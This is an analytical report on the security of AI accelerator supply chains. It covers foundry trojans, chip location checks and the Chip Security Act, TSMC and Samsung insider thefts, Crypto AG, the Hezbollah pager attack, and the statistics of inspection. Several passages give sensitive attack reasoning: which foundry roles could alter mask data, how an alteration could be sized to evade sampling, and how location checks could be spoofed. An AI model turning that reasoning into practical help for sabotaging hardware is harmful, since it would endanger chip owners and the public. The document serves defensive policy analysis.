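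An invasion is therefore an unlikely way to get new trojans into American clusters. Losing the supply of chips would do far more harm, and sooner. But chips already in service could become less safe. Whoever held TSMC's computers might have the layouts of several generations of accelerators, along with test programs and perhaps copies of keys. They could search those files for design flaws in chips that the owners couldn't replace because the supply had stopped.

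A slower takeover, in which Beijing gained political control over Taiwan without a war, would be harder for customers to handle because the plants and sales offices might keep running as before. Some customers would go on buying, at least until another supplier had enough capacity. A buyer could decide in advance which political changes would end its trust in new chips, such as Chinese officials gaining a say over appointments at TSMC.

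### The H20 dispute

A government can ask a chip's designer to add a tracking or shutdown feature, and suspicion of such features has already become a diplomatic problem. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20 chip. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) reports that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents. The regulator cited unnamed American AI experts as saying that Nvidia had mature technology for locating its chips and disabling them remotely.

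Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The regulator's statement cited the experts' claim and American lawmakers' calls for tracking, but offered no technical proof. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* points out that a summons isn't usually a penalty under Chinese law.

The summons came about two weeks after the Trump administration let Nvidia resume H20 sales to China. Chinese officials may have feared a hidden feature, wanted to push buyers towards Chinese chips, or both. They later discouraged companies from buying the H20. The dispute is good evidence that a credible proposal for a backdoor can deter foreign buyers, but it does little to show that the H20 had one.

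### Location checks and where they stand

The proposal was the Chip Security Act, which Republican Bill Huizenga and Democrat Bill Foster introduced in the US House of Representatives in May 2025 to catch smuggling. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes three ways to comply with the draft: facility inspections, company statements, or signals sent by the chips. Companies could therefore comply without a location signal, and reporting a chip's location doesn't require any ability to switch it off.

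In March 2026, the chip industry's American trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, but never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it.

The bill gained momentum in November after reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). Faisal reports that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act and a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China. The bill was not yet law. The version Faisal describes would make the Commerce Department require either location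 tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.

On 30 November 2026, before the law required it, Nvidia said that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their locations from server data and from how long messages take to arrive.

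The timing method relies on the speed of light. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most 100*t* kilometres away. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. To fake a location, a smuggler would have to steal the chip's identity key and have another machine answer from the right place.

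In practice, networks are slower and less direct than this. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, that the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not to identify which company's building a chip is in.

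### For and against mandated features

O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue for such features in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Location checks would let honest owners prove cheaply that they still have their chips, so governments might feel less need to extend export bans to countries where smuggling is a risk. The paper also discusses offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence. This could help countries enforce an agreement on AI safety by giving each side some assurance that the other couldn't secretly ignore it.

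Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that a built-in shutdown feature would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit. Its main precedent is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that gave the government access and that the NSA promoted in 1993. Researchers soon found serious flaws in the chip, and its existence undermined users' trust. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants foreign customers to trust its products. The argument applies much better to remote shutdown than to location reports. Nvidia also distinguishes hardware switches from optional software that the user controls, but that distinction is harder to maintain now that some customers must run its tracking software.

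O'Gara and colleagues accept that the features would need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states, and safeguards against leaking owners' trade secrets. Under a licensing system, compliant chips could also stop working if the body that issues licences collapsed, lost its signing key or came under hostile control.

A mandated shutdown feature would also help a malicious foundry. The circuit that stops the chip would already be in the layout, so a trojan would need only a second, hidden way to activate it. An inspector who found the shutdown circuit would think it belonged there. A location check without a shutdown function would help an attacker much less, though someone who subverted it could still hide a stolen chip or learn where other chips were.

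Some of these features need only new firmware, so an owner could patch a flaw in them. But a smuggler might be able to remove a firmware-only feature. Making it harder to remove means building more of it into the silicon.

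## Judging what spies and insiders could do

A government that can't persuade TSMC to alter a chip could try to recruit one of the company's engineers or break into its computers. Spies and competitors have done both to chip companies many times, but the known cases are thefts. In 2026 Taiwan's courts and prosecutors dealt with two cases in which TSMC engineers copied secret files. The cases show how outsiders got access to a foundry, how long they kept it and how the company found out.

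### The 2-nanometre case

Chen Li-ming worked in a yield engineering unit at TSMC's Fab 12, then moved to the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which supplies TSMC with equipment. According to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026), he wanted TSMC to choose more of his new employer's machines for its advanced processes. He asked former colleagues for details of the etching steps, in which a machine cuts patterns into the wafer.

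Domino Theory's *Former TSMC engineer gets 10 years for chip secrets theft*, drawing on the court's summary, reports that in August 2023 Wu Ping-chun, who still worked at TSMC, met Chen Li-ming in an external meeting room at the company's headquarters. Wu opened a file on a work laptop, and Chen Li-ming photographed the screen with a phone. In May 2025 another TSMC engineer, Ko Yi-ping, did much the same at home, using a remote connection to open the file.

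A third source, Chen Wei-chieh, didn't have permission to use the database that held the files. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) reports that he logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's account between May 2024 and June 2025, photographed what he found and sent the pictures to Chen Li-ming. Domino Theory quotes the court as referring to 14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres, which is the generation after 2-nanometre, though some reports say the files concerned a 14-nanometre process.

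According to Bruyas (2026), in *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, TSMC's monitoring eventually detected "abnormal access" to confidential files. The company filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, about 23 months after the meeting at headquarters.

The monitoring may not have led investigators to Chen Wei-chieh at first. They detained the other three engineers in July 2025, but prosecutors didn't charge him until January 2026. Bruyas reports that Chen Li-ming identified him as an accomplice. According to a detention ruling by the trial court, 智慧財產及商業法院 (2026), Chen Wei-chieh replaced his phone and work laptop after hearing about the investigation. TSMC's account and monitoring records survived, and the court cited them as evidence against him.

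The investigators were also lucky. A Tokyo Electron employee deleted the photographs, but the files later reappeared for unknown reasons. She then told her employer, which told the authorities (謝, 2026, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*).

On 30 July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the engineers' last appeals, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. Chen Li-ming will serve ten years and Chen Wei-chieh six. Wu and Ko, who had confessed, received three and two years respectively. TSMC told the court that its secrets had gone no further than Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary.

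### The case involving China

Ten days earlier, prosecutors had indicted a former TSMC deputy manager for allegedly copying 21 confidential documents. According to Liu's *Ex-TSMC worker indicted for alleged trade secret theft*, prosecutors say the manager and Ding Xiaohu, a Chinese national with a Hong Kong passport, worked on a plan called the Blue Sea Project from May 2023 to February 2024. They allegedly wanted to start a materials analysis company in China, staff it with Taiwanese engineers, and use the documents to impress Chinese investors and technical experts.

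Prosecutors charged one former TSMC employee in the China-linked espionage case, although Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, says they charged four. Liu describes a single suspect, as does 吳 (2026) in *台積電前副理淪共諜！「藍海計畫」竊21件機密 遭起訴求刑7年*. CNA's *涉取得關鍵技術意圖外流中國 台積電前副理續羈押* (2026) names him as 陳志堅. Chen's figure may come from the Tokyo Electron case, which had four TSMC defendants. Prosecutors dropped the case against Ding, who died during the investigation.

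According to prosecutors, TSMC noticed irregularities and recovered every copy of the files before anyone could use them in China. But investigators found the alleged link to China while looking into Ding, whom they suspected of building a spy network. TSMC's monitoring could show that an employee was copying files, but apparently not who the copies were for.

### Korean cases

South Korean prosecutors have pursued thefts like these for longer. In December 2025 they indicted ten people, including former Samsung employees, over memory technology that went to the Chinese company CXMT. Prosecutors said one researcher copied out several hundred manufacturing steps by hand before leaving Samsung in 2016. Handwriting leaves no record on a computer, and the charges came about nine years later. Prosecutors reportedly found the evidence while following up an earlier case, in which a court had sentenced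 a former Samsung manager to seven years.

In 2022, an SK Hynix employee who was about to join Huawei printed thousands of pages about reducing defects. SK Hynix reportedly discovered this in a security check and went to the police, who arrested the employee in 2024. Separately, prosecutors accused a man who had worked for SK Hynix in China of taking about 11,000 photographs of documents before moving to Huawei's chip design company. Some of the documents concerned a die-bonding method that companies want to use in HBM, so this is the Korean case closest to AI hardware.

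The cases also show that senior employees can have wider access. In 2023 prosecutors charged a former Samsung and SK Hynix executive with using Samsung's plans to try to build a copycat chip plant in China. In a possible parallel in Taiwan, Domino Theory reports that prosecutors are investigating Lo Wei-jen, a former TSMC executive whom the company accuses of taking secrets to Intel.

### Hackers and the 2018 shutdown

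Hackers can target a company without meeting anyone inside it. The security company Proofpoint reported in July 2025 that three groups aligned with China had targeted Taiwan's chip industry between March and June. One group posed as graduate students looking for work and sent infected files to recruitment staff. The targets included companies that design, make and test chips. Proofpoint didn't identify a successful break-in, so the campaign is better evidence that the groups wanted access than that they got it.

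In January 2026, Taiwan's National Security Bureau reported an average of 2.63 million Chinese intrusion attempts a day against the island's critical infrastructure during 2025. That number is of little use for judging what spies could do at a foundry, because automated scans can produce millions of attempts and the count also includes attempts against hospitals and power companies.

Two older cases are more informative because the hackers got in. The Taiwanese security company CyCraft found that one group broke into at least seven Taiwanese chip companies in 2018 and 2019 and looked for chip designs and source code. The same group was reportedly inside the network of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 to early 2020. The Dutch newspaper NRC reported that NXP learned of the breach only because an airline found the same hackers in its own network and traced connections to NXP.

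TSMC's worst known infection reached the machines that make chips. In August 2018, staff connected a new machine to the network without first checking it for malware. A variant of the WannaCry worm spread to more than 10,000 machines at several sites, according to press accounts, and the company needed about three days to recover. TSMC noticed quickly because the worm made machines crash. The incident showed that malicious code could spread from one new machine to several plants, but stopping machines is much easier than making them print a slightly different circuit. The industry has since adopted SEMI E187, a security standard for new factory equipment that TSMC helped write.

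### From stealing recipes to changing chips

Stealing the 2-nanometre process doesn't show that someone could also alter an accelerator. The convicted engineers copied information about how TSMC processes its wafers, including machine settings and experimental results. Other TSMC cases involved similar information. In one, heard by Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court, the files covered the materials in a protective layer, cleaning solutions and plants' quality figures. The public accounts don't mention any engineer copying a customer's layout file or changing one.

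A layout file is also far too large to steal by photographing a screen. Suppose the file for an accelerator is 100 gigabytes and each photograph captures 5,000 characters, or about 5 kilobytes. Copying the whole file would take 20 million photographs. Even one square millimetre of an 814-square-millimetre die would take about 25,000, more than twice as many as the former SK Hynix employee allegedly took. Outside experts who wanted to study the design would need an electronic copy.

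Hackers are much better at copying data unnoticed. The NXP intrusion lasted two years. In that time, hackers could copy 100 gigabytes by taking 137 megabytes a day, which a large company might not notice.

The change can be as small as a few dozen gates to swap or rewire, a list that would fit on one sheet of paper. A spy agency could therefore have hackers steal the file, its own experts find the target, and an employee with the right access type in the change. The employee wouldn't have to understand the chip, and nobody would need to carry anything suspicious out of the plant.

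Making the change at the right moment would still be difficult. Chen Li-ming could photograph a file whenever a colleague was willing to open it, and could reschedule if a meeting fell through. But someone altering a layout has to act after the file arrives and before the masks are written. The employee also has to be working on the right job. If 20 engineers share the work and managers assign it at random, one recruit has a 5% chance of getting a particular product. A spy agency could wait for later products or recruit more engineers, but either way someone might report the operation.

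A thief can use a stolen document immediately, but an altered layout still has to pass the timing, design-rule and comparison checks described earlier. The altered data may also stay in the foundry's archive for years, where an investigator could compare them with the designer's original.

Tampering might be harder to notice than theft in one respect, because TSMC monitors for unusual access and an engineer could tamper with a file they were assigned to work on. To catch this, monitoring would have to distinguish the engineer's change from the many legitimate changes that a foundry makes to every layout.

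Recruitment would probably be harder too. Wu and Ko were helping an old acquaintance whose company already supplied TSMC, and they could tell themselves that better etching machines would benefit everyone. An employee asked to hide a circuit in Nvidia's chip would probably struggle to find such a comfortable excuse, but might not need one if they faced threats or heavy debts.

### Whom a spy would have to recruit

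The number of recruits depends on the kind of tampering.

| Role | What this person could change | Could one person be enough? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation engineer | A customer's layout before the foundry makes masks | Possibly, for a small change that outside experts have worked out | File comparisons and a second engineer's review |
| File system administrator | Stored layouts and perhaps the access records | Possibly, with the same outside help | Checksums and records that someone else controls |
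| Mask shop engineer | The data or plate for one layer | Perhaps for cutting or joining wires, but probably not for adding logic | New logic usually needs matching changes on several layers |
| Process integration engineer, who makes the manufacturing steps work together | Settings that affect the strength or lifetime of transistors | Perhaps for making chips wear out early | Routine measurements on wafers, and side effects on other products |
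| Test engineer | Security settings, test results and sometimes keys | Yes, for copying keys or weakening chosen chips | Can't add a circuit |

The data preparation engineer is the most worrying of these for a fleet-wide implant. One such engineer could carry out Dorschel and colleagues' gate-swapping attack alone. A larger trojan may need more help, because yield engineers would investigate if it lowered the yield or produced odd test results, and the attacker would want one of them to find an innocent explanation.

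Needing that second recruit would move the attack from the middle to the hardest of the NSA's grades for access. The Tokyo Electron case shows that one outsider with the right friends can find three willing sources inside TSMC in two years. But all three provided the same kind of information, and any one would have been useful alone. A data preparation engineer and a yield engineer who are needed together are useful only if both agree, and the spy may have no friends in either department.

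Hackers who reached the systems that store or prepare chip layouts might not need to recruit insiders. Foundries have strong reasons to keep those systems separate from office email, and the 2025 phishing campaign isn't evidence that anyone reached them. But the NXP case shows that hackers can stay inside a chip company long enough to learn how its systems fit together.

### How well controls and laws worked

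TSMC's controls were better at detecting the copying than preventing it. In another case, about an older 0.13-micron process, TSMC said it strictly controls its offices and remote connections to its servers (智慧財產及商業法院, 2026). Those controls didn't stop Ko from opening a secret file at home while a visitor photographed the screen. Software can restrict copying and printing, but it can't easily detect someone photographing a screen in a private house.

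Chen Wei-chieh's use of a borrowed password is more relevant to tampering. A natural defence for mask data is to require a second engineer to approve every change, but that doesn't help if one engineer can log in as two people. Chen did roughly that for over a year to read files. Requiring a physical key or a fingerprint for each approval would make this harder.

We can't tell from these cases how often TSMC's monitoring succeeds, because nobody knows how many thefts it has missed. Even the thefts it caught took a long time to detect. A frontier accelerator can go from layout file to finished chips in much less than 23 months, so a foundry that took that long to find an altered layout would already have shipped the chips.

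Taiwan's laws are mainly about theft. Amendments to the National Security Act in 2022 introduced heavier penalties for taking trade secrets in "national core key technologies". These include chip manufacturing below 14 nanometres and the gases, chemicals and equipment it needs. Where the secrets go also matters. According to Domino Theory, the prosecution depended on Tokyo Electron being a foreign company, even though Chen Li-ming worked for its Taiwanese branch. 章 (2026) points out in *台積電洩密案之營業秘密保護討論* that lawmakers wrote these rules with China in mind, but the two prominent cases of 2025 involved a Japanese supplier and an American competitor.

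Those provisions might not cover an engineer who altered a customer's layout without copying any of TSMC's secrets. Under Taiwan's criminal code, the maximum sentence for changing someone else's computer records without authorisation is five years in prison, half of what Chen Li-ming received for his photographs. Prosecutors would probably look for more serious charges if a foreign state was behind the change, but no court has yet decided such a case.

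## Comparing with suppliers that states did compromise

Intelligence agencies have compromised products on a large scale at least twice by controlling the company that sold them, which meant they didn't have to recruit engineers at somebody else's factory. They did this with cipher machines during and after the Cold War and with pagers and radios in Lebanon in 2024. Both operations succeeded, so they are good evidence of how far states will go to compromise hardware, but they are weaker evidence about foundries because someone tampering with an AI chip at TSMC would lack advantages that these agencies had.

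### Crypto AG

Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland, made machines that governments used to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020), a Washington Post article, tells the company's story using internal histories by the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service. These histories give the agencies' own view of their success, but neither government disputed that they were authentic.

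The founder, Boris Hagelin, cooperated with American intelligence long before it owned his company. In 1951 he agreed to sell his best machines only to countries that the United States approved, and older, weaker models to the rest. American officials also considered asking him to rig the machines, but his friend William Friedman, the leading American codebreaker, was sure Hagelin would think that went too far.

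Hagelin may not have kept even the limited deal. Miller writes that he kept to it from the start, but according to Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON*, unsold stock piled up, and in 1957 he covertly sold 347 of his newer machines to countries on the forbidden list.

The NSA got its chance to rig Hagelin's machines in the mid-1960s, when electronics replaced gears and he needed outside help. An NSA analyst had realised that a circuit could seem to produce an endless stream of random characters while repeating itself often enough for the agency's computers to find the pattern. In 1967 Crypto AG released the H-460, an electronic machine whose inner workings the NSA had designed. The rigged machines didn't transmit their keys or contain an obvious back door. The agency still had to intercept the messages, but it could sometimes decode in seconds what would otherwise have taken months.

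In 1970 the CIA and the BND bought Crypto AG in equal shares for about $5.75 million. A Liechtenstein law firm hid their ownership behind shell companies and bearer shares, which don't require owners' names in the registration documents. The BND agreed in 1993 to sell its half to the CIA for $17 million, and the CIA remained an owner until the company broke up in 2018.

More than 120 countries used Crypto AG's machines. The files identify at least 62 customers, including Iran, Saudi Arabia, India, Pakistan, Argentina and the Vatican. The Soviet Union and China never bought any, because they suspected the company's ties to the West. Crypto AG always made at least two versions of its products, a secure one for friendly governments and a rigged one for the rest. At times in the 1980s, about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded had been encrypted on Crypto AG machines.

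### How the secret survived

No public source says how many staff knew of the CIA's involvement. The company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, and most of them did not know. Only one member of the first board after the sale knew. Miller reports that every chief executive before 2001 knew, as did Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician whom the agencies recruited in 1979 as the company's scientific adviser. Every six weeks Widman met American and German codebreakers, then brought new designs back to the engineers. The designs had to pass the usual statistical tests, and their weaknesses had to look like human error if anyone found them.

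Some engineers noticed anyway. Peter Frutiger apparently fixed Syria's machines without permission, and the chief executive fired him in 1977 after the NSA complained that it could no longer read Syrian messages. The next year the chief executive hired Mengia Caflisch, although the NSA considered her "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague concluded that they could break one machine by comparing just 100 characters of encrypted text with the original message. Caflisch later designed an algorithm that the NSA feared it couldn't break, and the factory had put it into 50 machines before executives found out. The executives sold those machines to banks to keep them away from governments.

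Swiss investigators also came close. The fullest account is *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), a report by the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, the parliamentary committee that oversees Switzerland's intelligence services. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the federal police that German and American agencies owned the company and had it weaken machines for export. Army signals specialists didn't obtain a suitable machine until 1982, from a neighbouring country. Its circuit didn't match the user documentation, so tampering was possible, but a year later they reported that they could neither prove nor disprove the claim.

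Those specialists had an insider's tip and a physical machine, and they still couldn't settle the question. An accelerator is far more complicated than that machine. But Nvidia has the original design of its chips and could compare a suspect chip with it, while the inquiry mentions the specialists having only the company's own documentation as a reference.

Customers had suspicions too. After losing the Falklands War in 1982, Argentina became convinced that its machines had leaked secrets. Widman flew to Buenos Aires and blamed an outdated speech scrambler, and Argentina kept buying. In 1986 President Reagan publicly described messages between Libya and its embassy in East Berlin. Iran, which used Crypto AG's machines and knew that Libya did too, began to worry.

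In 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, a Crypto AG salesman who knew nothing about the operation, and held him for nine months. The company paid $1 million, secretly supplied by the BND, for his release and dismissed him soon afterwards. Bühler took his suspicions to the Swiss press. In 1995 the Baltimore Sun exposed parts of the NSA's relationship with the company. At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, but Iran started buying again almost immediately.

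The Swiss police questioned Bühler and 20 other current or former Crypto AG staff and board members in 1994. According to the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, only two could describe any alleged tampering, and the others had just heard rumours. The police closed the case in 1995 without finding out who owned the company. Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known since autumn 1993, but it told the police that it had no sign of foreign agencies behind the company. Within the service, only the chief and one or two others knew at any time.

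The full story came out in 2020, 50 years after the purchase, because journalists obtained the internal histories. Switzerland suspended the export licences of the successor companies. The governments that had bought the machines said very little, and Swissinfo suggests this was because any complaint would have meant admitting their own negligence.

### The pagers and radios

Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party, switched to pagers in early 2024 because Israel had been listening to its mobile phones, and Israel had prepared for the switch. The Irish Times' *How Israel secretly made the pagers used in Lebanon explosives attack* (2024) describes BAC Consulting, a company in Hungary that appeared to make pagers under contract for the Taiwanese brand Gold Apollo. Three intelligence officers said it was an Israeli front, and that at least two more shell companies hid the people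 behind it. BAC supplied ordinary pagers to other clients and had Hezbollah's made separately.

*How Hezbollah was fooled into purchasing explosive pagers*, a Reuters investigation in The Times of Israel, explains how the agents used a real company's name. Gold Apollo's chairman said that a former employee and her boss had approached him about three years earlier. He licensed them to design their own products and sell them under his brand, and he says he knew nothing of the plot. Their pager's unusually bulky battery pack concealed a small explosive charge and a detonator that had no metal parts for an X-ray to detect.

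Neither the pager nor the battery existed on the open market, which might have made a careful buyer suspicious. Someone therefore created a website, two online battery shops and forum posts praising the battery. Intelligence officers who spoke to Reuters thought these looked like a deception operation. A salesperson offered the pagers to Hezbollah's procurement manager at a very low price, then kept lowering it until he agreed.

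When the pagers arrived in February 2024, Hezbollah put them through airport security scanners, which raised no alarm. Israeli officials believe it also took some apart and may have X-rayed them, according to a press account quoted in Schneier's *More Details on Israel Sabotaging Hezbollah Pagers and Walkie-Talkies*. Users later noticed that the batteries ran down too quickly. The explosive and its wrapping took up about a third of the battery pack, so the pack stored much less energy than its weight suggested. Comparing its capacity with its weight would have shown that something was wrong, but Hezbollah was still handing out pagers hours before the attack. News reports soon afterwards said Israel had acted when it did because it feared discovery, though Israel has not published a full account.

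On 17 September 2024 thousands of pagers exploded, most of them after beeping as if a message had arrived. Walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The two attacks killed 39 people and wounded more than 3,400, according to Reuters, and many victims had injured eyes or missing fingers. The Washington Post reported that Israel began getting the walkie-talkies into Lebanon in 2015, before the pagers, and used them to eavesdrop for nine years.

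### How a foundry attack would differ

| | Crypto AG | Hezbollah's pagers | Altered accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the supplier | The CIA and BND owned it | Israeli agents ran the front companies | The foundry is independent, so the attacker must pressure, bribe or hack it |
| Control of the design | Codebreakers wrote the algorithms | Agents designed the pager and battery | The fabless designer has the original |
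| Choice of victim | Rigged versions for chosen governments | One known buyer | Every buyer of the chip, if the change is in the mask data |
| People in the secret | Executives, an adviser and officials in several countries; total unknown | Unknown | Perhaps one insider and outside experts; more if a government gives the order |
| Life of the operation | 48 years of ownership | Seven months after delivery for the pagers, about nine years for the radios | Until the designer replaces the altered layer or owners retire the chips |
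| After exposure | Some customers left in the 1990s; successors lost export licences in 2020 | The attack revealed itself, and the fronts had served their purpose | Customers still depend on the foundry and start checking its other chips |

**Control of the supplier.** Crypto AG had about 180 employees when the agencies decided to buy it, and they could pay for it out of a secret budget. TSMC is a listed company worth more than a trillion dollars, so nobody could buy it secretly. A foundry under friendly pressure is more like Crypto AG before 1970, when Hagelin still owned it. He liked the United States and took its money, yet the first NSA-designed machine came 16 years after the dinner agreement. The CIA also worried about what would happen if he sold the company or died. The CIA's experience suggests that an independent supplier may cooperate but is hard to rely on for decades.

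The Israeli agents had a licence to use Gold Apollo's brand. They had their own pagers assembled in Israel instead of trying to alter pagers in Gold Apollo's factory, so they didn't depend on the company's cooperation.

In both operations the attackers designed the product, so the buyer had no untampered original to compare it with. The buyer of an AI chip would have the same problem if a state secretly controlled the chip's designer or a company that licensed circuits to the designer. The two cases are therefore much closer precedents for tampering by a design company than by a foundry. They should also worry cluster owners who buy management controllers or optical modules from small suppliers, because a state could buy or imitate a small supplier far more easily than TSMC.

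**Choice of victim.** Crypto AG could sell a secure machine to one government and a rigged one to its neighbour. To do the same with an accelerator, a foundry would need a second, altered set of masks or a hidden setting that someone could switch on for chosen chips at final test. The exception is a chip made for one company. Google's TPUs, for example, go into its own data centres, so an attacker who altered their masks would know the victim almost as surely as Israel did with Hezbollah's pagers.

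Crypto AG's secret survived for decades, even though officials in several countries knew it and some of the company's own engineers could see that the algorithms were weak. Its executives could dismiss Frutiger, overrule Caflisch and send the 50 secure machines to banks. A government that had taken over TSMC would have similar power over employees who asked questions, but one bribed engineer would not, so Crypto AG is a much better guide to a captured foundry than to a lone insider.

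The NSA knew its work on Crypto AG's machines was succeeding because it could read the messages, and it noticed when Syria's messages became unreadable. An attacker who put a shutdown trojan in an accelerator would get no such feedback during the years the trojan lay dormant. The attacker could test it on a chip bought on the open market, but that wouldn't show whether the shutdown signal could reach a particular cluster.

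**Consequences after exposure.** Israel needed the pagers to work only once, as would an attacker using a trojan to disable a cluster in a crisis. Crypto AG had to keep its customers, and many stayed even after the newspaper stories. This is some evidence that buyers react slowly to suspicion, although the customers couldn't be sure the stories were true. Neither case shows how badly proof of tampering would hurt TSMC, because neither involved an owner with a business of that size to lose.

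### Operations that nobody has exposed

The public record contains only the operations that somebody exposed. Nobody knows how many others succeeded and stayed secret, and some of those could have involved a foundry. The lack of public foundry cases is therefore less reassuring, but it isn't a reason to think foundry tampering is more likely than it seemed before anyone looked at the record.

Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that a foundry has secretly altered a customer's chip at least once. Let *d* be the chance that the public would know about it by now if it had happened. Since no such case is known, the estimate should change as follows:

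new odds = old odds × (1 − *d*)

Crypto AG gives a rough idea of *d*. Its ownership became public 50 years after the purchase. If half of all such operations surfaced within 50 years, there would be a 13% chance that one begun ten years ago had surfaced by now, and the 10% estimate would fall only to 8.8%. If half surfaced within 25 years, which is how long it took the Baltimore Sun to partially expose Crypto AG, the chance would be 24% and the estimate would fall to 7.8%. If such operations nearly always surfaced within ten years, with *d* at 90%, the estimate would fall to 1.1%.

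One case is a poor basis for an exposure rate. The true rate would be lower if other operations are still secret. It may be higher for foundry trojans, because the trojan stays in the chip and the designer can compare the chip with the original design. Even so, the lack of public foundry cases probably justifies lowering an estimate of compromise by a tenth or a quarter, not by a factor of ten. It justifies almost no change for chips only two years old, since at the 50-year rate only about 3% of operations would have become public in that time.

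The public leads also point to sellers more than manufacturers. Miller reports that the CIA secretly acquired a second encryption company and supported a third. According to a fact sheet that the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation received in 2007, many makers of encryption devices deliberately weakened them for certain customers at the urging of American intelligence and some of its allies. The committee also found that another Swiss company had sold insecure devices to the Swiss government. Leaked documents about the NSA intercepting deliveries and the disputed reports of implanted server parts concern later stages of the supply chain.

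This pattern could mean that states prefer to compromise sellers, or that tampering at a foundry is harder to discover. A generous count gives four known cases: Crypto AG, the two other encryption companies and the pagers. If foundry tampering were as common as compromising sellers but only a quarter as likely to be discovered, there would be one known foundry case on average, and about a 37% chance of none. The absence of a known foundry case is therefore only weak evidence that states prefer sellers.

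A trojan that shut down a large cluster would be hard to hide once used, so the lack of such an event is fairly good evidence that nobody has carried out that attack, but it is little evidence about whether a dormant trojan exists. A trojan that copied keys could succeed for years without any visible effect, and operations of that kind are the most likely to be missing from the record.

The two cases are much stronger evidence about states' willingness to compromise suppliers than about how often foundries tamper with chips. The CIA helped sell rigged machines to Spain, Greece, Turkey and Italy, all members of NATO, over the objections of its German partners. A buyer therefore can't rule out tampering just because an allied government has power over the supplier.

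## Estimating the odds and the cost of discovery

A state that is willing to compromise a supplier still has to decide whether altering an AI chip is worth the trouble. It should go ahead only if

chance of success × value − chance of discovery × loss − cost > what the next best method offers

The inputs below are illustrative unless a named source supplies them, so the results show which guesses matter, not how likely an attack is.

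Suppose a government values shutting down a rival's cluster at 100 units. It estimates that an altered chip has a 20% chance of working and a 40% chance of being discovered. It expects to lose 30 units if the chip is discovered, and the operation costs 5. The attack is worth 20 − 12 − 5 = 3 units. If a firmware attack has a 15% chance of working and a 50% chance of discovery, with a loss of 5 units if discovered and an operation cost of 1, it is worth 15 − 2.5 − 1 = 11.5 units. The government would therefore choose the firmware attack, even though altering the chip also has a positive expected value.

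### The arithmetic of inspection

Let *p* be the share of chips that carry an alteration, and *d* the chance that inspecting one altered chip reveals it. If inspectors pick chips at random, *n* inspections find the alteration with probability

1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

An attacker who alters one chip in a thousand is hard to catch. If *d* is 50% and inspectors examine 1,000 chips, they have about a 39% chance of finding an implant, and the imaging will have destroyed all 1,000. An attacker who alters the mask data puts the implant in every chip, so *p* is 1. Even if each inspection has only a 5% chance of success, 20 inspections have about a 64% chance of finding the implant.

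The attacker therefore has to trade reach against secrecy. With *d* at 50%, the trade looks like this:

| Share of chips altered | Accelerators affected in the example cluster | Inspections for an even chance of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1% | 1,000 | About 140 |
| 0.1% | 100 | About 1,400 |

A hundred altered accelerators might be enough to steal keys, but not to stop the cluster. Putting a dormant circuit in every chip and activating it only in chosen ones doesn't avoid the risk of discovery, because anyone who buys a chip can look for the circuit.

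Random sampling matters when only some chips are altered. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) recommends combining destructive imaging with a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which the buyer picks which chips to destroy and keeps the rest. If the supplier chose the chips to destroy, it could hand over unaltered ones. The sample also has to cover every delivery, because the altered chips may all come from one lot of wafers.

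### Repeated looks at one mask

The 64% figure assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the implant, which is often wrong for a fleet-wide implant. Every chip made from an altered mask set has the same change in the same place, so if a microscope can't distinguish the altered gate from the intended one on the first chip, it probably can't on the twentieth either.

Suppose the inspectors' method cannot detect half of the alterations an attacker might choose, and each inspection has a 10% chance of detecting any one of the others. The average *d* is still 5%, but 20 inspections now detect the alteration only 44% of the time, and no number of inspections can raise that above 50%.

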